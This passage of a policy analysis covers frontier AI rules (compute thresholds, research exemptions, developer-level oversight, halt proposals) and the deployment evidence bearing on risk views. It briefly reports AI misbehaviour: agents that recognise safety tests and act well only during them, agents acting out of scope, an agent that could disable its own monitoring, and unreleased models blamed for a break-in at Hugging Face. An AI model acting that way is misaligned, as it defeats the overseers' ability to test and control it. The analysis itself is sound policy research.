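The workshops also identified most of the problems that legislators still face. Toner and Fist noted that "frontier" can mean the most advanced current models or any model above a certain level of risk. They preferred the first meaning because they wanted governments to learn about new capabilities as they appeared. California's legislators made a similar choice but acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

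Training compute has practical advantages as a threshold. It is fairly easy to measure, developers can estimate it before training, and it is closely related to capability for a given type of model. But Toner and Fist expected developers to look for creative ways to count it. They compared this to US rules that require banks to report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones.

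A year later OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by reasoning for longer. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this weakened the link between training compute and capability, because the same model can do better by using more compute to answer a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether dozens of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less training.

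Better training methods cause a similar problem. Suppose that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months. After *m* months, a model that once took 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes:

$$C(m)=10^{26}\times 2^{-m/8}$$

The compute needed to train an equally capable model falls to 10<sup>25</sup> operations after about 27 months, which is a tenth of the Californian threshold. If AI doubled the pace of research, this would take about 13 months. The threshold would still cover the newest large models, but not those that had reached the same level of danger with less compute.

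SB 53 addresses some of these criticisms. It counts the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training, but not the compute a model uses to answer questions. It also requires a state department to recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. People still disagree about which companies to cover. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., November 2026) lists that choice among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

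### Scientific models outside the rules

The biological model with the most training compute that Epoch AI found used a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the states' threshold.

Lowering the thresholds wouldn't be enough to cover narrow models, because all three laws apply only to general-purpose ones. A model that designs proteins may do many tasks within biology, but a court could easily decide that it isn't general-purpose. The Commission can designate smaller models, but only if they are general-purpose too.

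Research exemptions exclude more of these models from the laws. The EU Act doesn't apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and New York exempts academic research on AI at the state's accredited universities. These exemptions protect a great deal of useful work, but they also cover some of the specialised models most relevant to catastrophic risk, because many biological models come from universities. Toner and Fist left open the question of such models in 2023, and the three laws haven't resolved it. Their example was AlphaFold, a narrow model that they thought might be dangerous in a more advanced form.

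A state law could still apply if a general agent helped someone use a biological model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, as long as the frontier model contributed materially. This would help address misuse by novices who rely on an agent, but not by experts who don't need one.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. They suggest, for example, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI. The rules would apply to everything the company does that could create frontier risks, including how it protects its research secrets and watches for sabotage by its staff. They compare this with financial regulation, where a bank's products change often and their safety depends on how the bank is run.

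Their proposal deals well with combinations of models. They imagine a developer whose most capable agent lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, but who also owns a weaker model that has it. The two could be dangerous together even if neither is alarming alone, and a rule that judged each model separately might miss this. Supervising the whole company would also make it harder to avoid the rules by dividing work between many small models.

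The main weakness is that spending is also only a proxy for danger. If a newcomer reached the same capabilities for $200 million, the rules would not cover it until legislators lowered the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the models do. That seems right while frontier training is expensive, but less likely if cheap open-weight models catch up.

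The proposal doesn't solve the problem of scientific models either. Ball and Ramakrishnan explicitly leave narrow systems aside, and their spending test counts only research on AI meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks. Supervisors might examine a dangerous protein model if Google built it, because Google also builds frontier models, but a university that built the same model would be exempt. Rules for biological models would have to depend on what a model can do and what data it was trained on, regardless of who developed it.

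### Keeping narrow AI and halting the rest

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement doesn't oppose other AI, and it acknowledges that AI tools could greatly improve health and prosperity.

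The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, had proposed a more detailed division that year in *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre considers AI most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Under his proposal, developers could still build systems with one or two of these qualities, with stricter rules for stronger systems. This is more precise than allowing "narrow" AI and forbidding "general" AI, since it would treat a chess engine differently from a capable agent with internet access. But a highly intelligent biological model might have little autonomy and still be dangerous if misused, so the proposal would need a separate rule for such models.

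The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued on commercial and scientific grounds in a *New York Times* essay, *Silicon Valley Is Investing in the Wrong A.I.* (2025), that companies were spending too much on unreliable general systems and should put more into tools for particular problems in areas such as science and medicine. AlphaFold is the best example of such a tool, since it does one valuable job extremely well. Marcus's doubts look weaker after a year in which general models proved famous theorems and became much better at paid freelance projects. But the argument for building more tools like AlphaFold doesn't depend on general models being bad.

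The persistence of narrow models gives these proposals some support because it shows that specialised AI can be useful and profitable for years. A halt to frontier development wouldn't deprive banks of fraud detection or shops of demand forecasts, so society doesn't have to choose between superintelligence and no AI at all.

However, the persistence of narrow models doesn't show that they can do what people want general agents to do. A client who hires an agent to finish a varied freelance project can't replace it with a demand forecaster, and a mathematician can't use AlphaFold to prove a theorem. People might build specialised systems for many of these jobs, but the long use of fraud-scoring models isn't evidence that they would succeed. Supporters of a halt can reply that the benefits of more advanced agents aren't worth the risk. They may well be right, but this is an argument for giving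 up those benefits, and they would have to make it even if narrow AI were far more successful than it is.

### When a narrow agent might be safe enough

Yoshua Bengio and co-authors would allow some agents, but only under tight limits on what they know, what they can do or how far ahead they plan. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen, Bengio and others proposed that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods, because such an agent could recognise a safety test and behave well during it. A customer-service agent that forgets each case once the case is closed would be much less of a concern.

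Bengio and co-authors also propose a separate safeguard called a Scientist AI, which would model the world and answer questions about it without having goals of its own. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and block the action if the estimate was too high.

How low the limit has to be depends on how much the agent does. Suppose the safeguard allows any action with a probability of harm up to *τ*, and the agent takes *N* actions. In the worst case, with independent risks, the chance of at least one harmful action is:

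$$P=1-(1-\tau)^N$$

If *τ* is one in a million, an agent that takes 1,000 actions has at most a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, while one that takes a million actions could have a 63% chance. Most actions would presumably carry a risk far below the limit, so the real figures should be much lower. But the risk still grows with the number of actions, which is why a short, bounded job is easier to make safe than years of continuous work.

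The safeguard would also have to understand a great deal to predict accurately what a capable agent's actions would do. Developers would therefore still have to build a very capable general model, though one that doesn't act. A fraud scorer couldn't do this job, so its reliability isn't evidence that the plan would work.

### The lawsuit against frontier developers

On 12 November 2026, a group of non-profits that includes Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to halt frontier AI development (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

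The companies could answer that California's legislators considered these risks and chose transparency over a ban. But SB 53 states that it doesn't limit any rights or remedies under existing law, so complying with it wouldn't automatically defeat the lawsuit. The non-profits would still have to persuade a judge that a possible catastrophe makes building a model an unfair business practice today.

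A ruling for the non-profits would also have to define the models that the companies must stop developing, and the judge would face the same problems with compute thresholds as legislators have. The lawsuit seeks to block further development, so today's general models could stay in use alongside the narrow ones. The main commercial cost would then be losing whatever future models could do that today's can't. The profits that banks and retailers make from narrow models can't be used to estimate that loss.

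## Which deployment facts would change a safety conclusion

Statistics about narrow models are fairly easy to collect, but most of them barely help to decide between the competing views, because people on every side expect narrow models to be common, old and profitable. A judge or legislator trying to decide how dangerous frontier AI is would learn more from facts that the services picture, the concentration view and the slow-diffusion view predict differently. Most of those facts concern general agents, and several have no good published figure.

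### Statistics that hardly change the odds

The number of narrow models in use is weak evidence about frontier AI risk, because general agents can also build and use narrow models. How long those models have been in service adds little evidence, since cheap and well-tested models tend to stay in use whichever of these views is right.

The share of predictions that come from narrow models can hide a large increase in the use of general agents. Suppose a bank's narrow models make 10 million predictions a day and its general agents take 1,000 actions. The narrow share is 99.99%. If the agents start taking 100,000 actions a day, their activity has grown a hundredfold, but the narrow share falls only to 99%. Revenue is no better a guide, since Meta earned nearly all its money from advertising in the quarter before it released its first frontier model.

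An autonomy figure that covers every kind of AI can be uninformative. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies. For conversational AI and virtual agents, 59% said their teams' systems could act without routine review or finish whole processes without approval, compared with 56% for predictive analytics and machine learning. A fraud scorer that blocks payments automatically counts as autonomous on this measure, so the relevant facts are what general agents do and how much harm they could cause.

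### Consequential actions without human approval

An action is consequential if it is costly or hard to reverse, such as paying a supplier or deleting a database. On the services view, people or independent checks can keep control of these actions without losing much. Ngo's argument about overseers implies that companies will remove people from oversight once they slow the work down. On the slow-diffusion view, the share of consequential actions taken without approval should stay low for years, especially in hospitals and banks.

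A low share today fits all three views, so the trend matters more. Suppose a rapid rise in high-stakes work is 60% likely if the concentration view is right and 15% likely if the slow-diffusion view is right. Seeing such a rise would give a likelihood ratio of 4, which would move someone from even odds between the two to 80% confidence in the concentration view.

The best data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's programming interface. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible.

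Neither figure gives the share of calls that were both irreversible and unsupervised. It could be anywhere from zero to 0.8%, which is about 8,000 calls in the sample. If supervision were unrelated to reversibility, it would be about 0.2%. The true share could be lower because people check risky actions more carefully, or higher because they supervise complex work less, as human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

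These are also Claude's own classifications, and they cover one company's customers. Anthropic couldn't see whether someone reviewed an action later, and couldn't always tell whether the action was real or part of a test.

How often users approve an agent's actions is an imperfect measure of how much control they have. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may work well for editing code, where people can usually undo a mistake, but it would be a poor way to supervise payments.

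Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. The study excluded non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of activity and probably the least supervised.

Results from company surveys vary much more widely. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* reports that 41% of 1,754 business and government leaders said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 2% of British financial firms had agents that acted with little human involvement. Finance is unusually cautious, but the difference in wording probably matters too, since a manager can still review a decision that an agent has approved.

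Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports that the share of companies that let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, or plan to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Companies are unlikely to have changed their minds that fast, so some of the drop is probably noise.

A better measure would be the share of irreversible actions that no person could have stopped in time. If that share stayed flat for several years in firms where agents were cheap and reliable, people who expect competition to remove human control should become less confident. A rapid rise in medicine, payments or infrastructure should make people who rely on slow adoption more worried.

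### What agents have permission to do

Permissions limit how much damage an agent can do if its supervisors fail. Under Drexler's approach, each job should have its own specific permissions. If Ngo's argument is right, whichever agent coordinates the work will probably accumulate broad permissions. On the slow-diffusion view, an agent's permissions should grow as people come to trust it.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracked 177,436 public tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that let agents change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads.

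The number of servers (packages of tools) that let agents make payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of public tools grew 36-fold over the same period. The increase in payment servers is therefore less alarming than it looks on its own, because it roughly matches the growth in agent tools generally.

General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, are more worrying because one permission covers many actions. Their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50% while their share of published servers stayed near 21%, so a count of servers would not have shown the increase.

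Stein's figures measure downloads rather than actions, and 90% of server downloads were mainly for software development and other IT work. The figures may mostly reflect what programmers were trying out. They also exclude tools that companies build privately.

Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that about three in ten organisations would let an agent change a live system with nobody checking its work. Only 49% of the 1,100 IT and security managers surveyed said they could see and audit every action an agent took. About a quarter named explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least common choice. The survey's apparent sponsor, Illumio, sells security software, but a permission list enforced by other software does have an advantage over instructions to the agent, because it still works if the agent ignores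 them.

Incident surveys are harder to use. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, doesn't give a failure rate in that headline figure. If every firm's agents did *N* tasks and overstepped on each with probability *p*, the share of firms with at least one incident would be:

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

A finding that 65% of firms had at least one failure is consistent with a failure in about one task in 950 if each firm's agents did 1,000 tasks, or one in 950,000 if they did a million. Incident databases can't be used to work out a failure rate either, unless someone also records how much work the agents did.

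The biggest gap in the data is how many agents have permission to retrain, replace or redirect other models. There seems to be no published count, though Meta and Google have described agents that do some of this. Evidence that firms kept these permissions narrow and separate even after agents became reliable would support Drexler's view, while evidence that a few agents had come to hold most of them would support the concentration view.

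### What organisations are building now

A change in the general-purpose share appears much sooner among newly built systems than among all systems in service, as the example of organisations replacing 10% of their models a year illustrated. The share among new systems mainly tests the slow-diffusion view. Drexler now accepts that general models can provide bounded services, and people who hold the concentration view can expect general agents to build many narrow models, so neither has to predict a particular share.

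No survey seems to report this figure directly, but the British financial surveys allow a rough estimate. If the total number of systems grew by a factor of 2.3 between 2024 and 2026, the minimum, generative AI accounted for about 86% of the net increase. Faster growth would lower that share, though it would stay above 56%. The regulators changed their definitions between the surveys, and a net increase leaves out new narrow models that replaced old ones. Even so, general systems probably made up a far larger share of new installations than their 17% share in 2024.

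Regulators could get a better figure by asking firms which systems they deployed in the past year and whether AI helped build them. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new tool servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. These servers provide tools for agents and are not prediction models, but the increase shows how quickly AI assistance can spread.

If new systems in hospitals and courts were still mostly narrow after general ones had become equally cheap and reliable, that would support the slow-diffusion view of those fields. It would provide little evidence about how AI companies use AI internally.

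### Specialists against a unified agent

The services picture would gain the most support if a team of bounded specialists matched a unified agent on long tasks at equal cost in a direct comparison. If Drexler is right, that result is likely. Ngo and Shah would expect the unified agent to win on work that people can't divide in advance. The slow-diffusion view doesn't depend on the outcome.

There doesn't seem to be a good figure for how general models compare with teams of specialist models. METR's time horizons don't measure this, and the Nvidia researchers who favour small models didn't test them as replacements for larger ones.

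A fair test would use tasks that take skilled people several days, including some whose later steps depend on earlier discoveries. Each side would get the same budget, which would have to cover coordination, checking and any human design. The coordinator would also need limits, such as losing its memory and permissions after each task. Otherwise, the specialists might win only because a general agent was directing them.

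Suppose the unified agent completes half the tasks and the specialists come within five percentage points of that. If this result were 70% likely on Drexler's view and 20% likely on Ngo's, the likelihood ratio would be 3.5 in favour of Drexler's view. If the specialists did much worse, the result would favour Ngo's view, particularly if the gap widened as the tasks got longer.

### How many base models lie underneath

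Thousands of services might depend on only a few foundation models. Drexler's 2019 report suggested that many services would be developed separately, while Barnett's revision and the concentration view both predict a few shared models. The slow-diffusion view makes no firm prediction on this point.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The index covers only prominent, general-purpose, public products, so it can't show how many AI services overall rely on those families. Nine of the agents let customers choose between providers, which makes it easier to switch after a failure.

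A simple count of base models can also mislead when one is much more popular than the others. If model *i* supports a share *s* of the services, the effective number of models is:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Three models with equal shares give an effective number of 3. If their shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, the effective number is about 2.6, even if there are 10,000 services. The real shares aren't public.

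*Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* argues that customers can direct services built on the same model towards different ends, but that this doesn't remove a flaw in the model. But Staufer and colleagues point out that evaluators have an easier job when they only need to understand a handful of models.

Researchers could test whether services err independently by giving them the same difficult cases. Suppose two services share a base model and each misses 10% of dangerous plans. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same plan about 1% of the time. If researchers find a rate near that, critics of Drexler's safety case should become less confident. If the rate is close to 10%, people who rely on AI systems to check one another should be worried.

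### How far internal models are ahead

All the deployment data above could miss the most dangerous models if developers keep them private. On the concentration view, private models are likely to pull further ahead of released ones, because AI that speeds up research can help its own developer first. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that there will be time to adapt is strongest if this lead stays small, since people outside the companies can then study similar models. It is unclear what the services picture implies about the size of the lead.

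In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who described some internal models as far more powerful than the public ones but gave no measurement. But unreleased models helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, so the gap has mattered in practice.

A LessWrong user's estimate sounds much smaller. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) compared two unreleased Anthropic models on a METR chart with public models of the same date. The unreleased models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the chart's trend of 29 points a year.

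The two accounts are compatible because dprkay took each pair to be versions of the same underlying model. Comparing versions of one model can't show how far the best internal model is ahead of the best public one on a given day. If a company released every model four months after finishing it, its internal lead would be about 10 points.

Another measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text before later training, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse OpenAI's figures for 13 models, and their chart also marks an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year. A gap of 0.05 between an internal and a public model would equal about four months of progress at the recent pace, or more than two years at the earlier one.

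Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning after pretraining. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do as agents.

Outside evaluators can't supply the missing information on their own. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models. METR saw internal evidence at Anthropic, but much of what the company redacted had several plausible interpretations even for people who could read it.

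Some models also fall between public and internal. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists several that companies released only to selected organisations in early 2026. Every few months, developers could report how far their internal models are ahead of the models available to everyone, and how far they are ahead of the models available to selected customers.

*The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, reports that in 2025 OpenAI planned to hold back for months a model that had reached gold-medal level in mathematics. If regular reports showed that internal models were a few weeks ahead of public ones, people who fear a hidden frontier should worry somewhat less. A lead that grew to a year would make public deployment a poor guide to frontier risk, however slowly businesses adopted AI.

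### Shared dependence among narrow systems

The risk of systemic failure depends mainly on how many narrow models would fail together. Researchers who worry about systemic risk expect many to. People who hold the concentration view can agree and still expect society to recover. Drexler's picture is safer if the links between models are weak, but the slow-diffusion view implies that organisations may be slow to remove those links.

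Third parties supplied 53% of the high-materiality AI systems that British financial firms reported in 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many systems shared a supplier. No one seems to have published an estimate of how strongly failures of narrow models are correlated across firms. Regulators could compare the dates of failures, or run drills in which a common supplier is unavailable. If staff restored every essential service by hand, people should worry less about a permanent catastrophe. If the backups failed too, even people who think only frontier models matter should give narrow models more attention.

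Now imagine two firms that each run 1,000 narrow models. At the first, 50 engineers look after 20 models each. Every engineer has a 1% chance per year of releasing a change that breaks all 20. At the second, a single agent can retrain and redeploy all 1,000, and has a 1% chance per year of breaking them all. The expected number of broken models is the same:

$$50\times0.01\times20=10 \qquad\qquad 0.01\times1000=10$$

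But if the engineers' mistakes are independent, the chance that the first firm loses 200 or more models in a year is less than one in ten billion. At the second firm it is 1%. An attacker would also need to compromise 50 engineers' accounts at the first firm but only one agent at the second. An inventory of models and their years in service would be the same at both firms.

The second firm could keep its agent and reduce the danger by letting it change only 20 models a day. If separate monitoring had a 90% chance of catching a bad change before each new batch, the change would break about 22 models on average instead of 1,000. This protection works only if the agent has no permission to alter the monitoring. The first firm could be less safe than it looks, because one faulty program that all 50 engineers use might break every model.

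### The evidence in one table

These facts overlap, so simply multiplying their likelihood ratios would be a mistake. For example, the firms that grant broad permissions may be the same ones that stop requiring approval.

| Fact | What each view makes likely | Best figure in 2026 | Result that should change a mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential actions without approval | Services: can stay low. Concentration: rises. Slow diffusion: rises late | No direct figure; at most 0.8% of calls in Anthropic's sample were irreversible and unsupervised | A rapid rise in high-stakes work counts against slow diffusion |
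| Agents' permissions | Services: specific to each job. Concentration: broad and held by few agents. Slow diffusion: grow with trust | Tools for acting made up 65% of downloads (Stein); no figure for control of other models | A few agents holding most permissions favours concentration |
| General-purpose share of new systems | Services and concentration: either. Slow diffusion: low in high-stakes fields | No direct figure; roughly 56% to 86% of net growth in UK finance | A high share in hospitals and courts counts against slow diffusion |
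| Specialists against unified agents at equal cost | Services: specialists match. Concentration: unified agents win. Slow diffusion: either | No good figure | A match on long tasks favours services |
| Independent base models | Services: many in the 2019 version. Concentration: few. Slow diffusion: either | Nearly all of 30 leading agents used three model families (Staufer and colleagues) | Mostly shared errors weaken the safety case for services |
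| Internal lead over public models | Services: no clear prediction. Concentration: grows. Slow diffusion: safest if small | No agreed figure; estimates range from three weeks (dprkay) to "far more powerful" (Mills) | A growing lead weakens reassurance from slow adoption |
| Shared dependence among narrow systems | Services: safest if weak. Concentration: strong links possible but recoverable. Slow diffusion: slow to fix | No figure for correlated failures | Failed backups in a drill strengthen the case for systemic risk |
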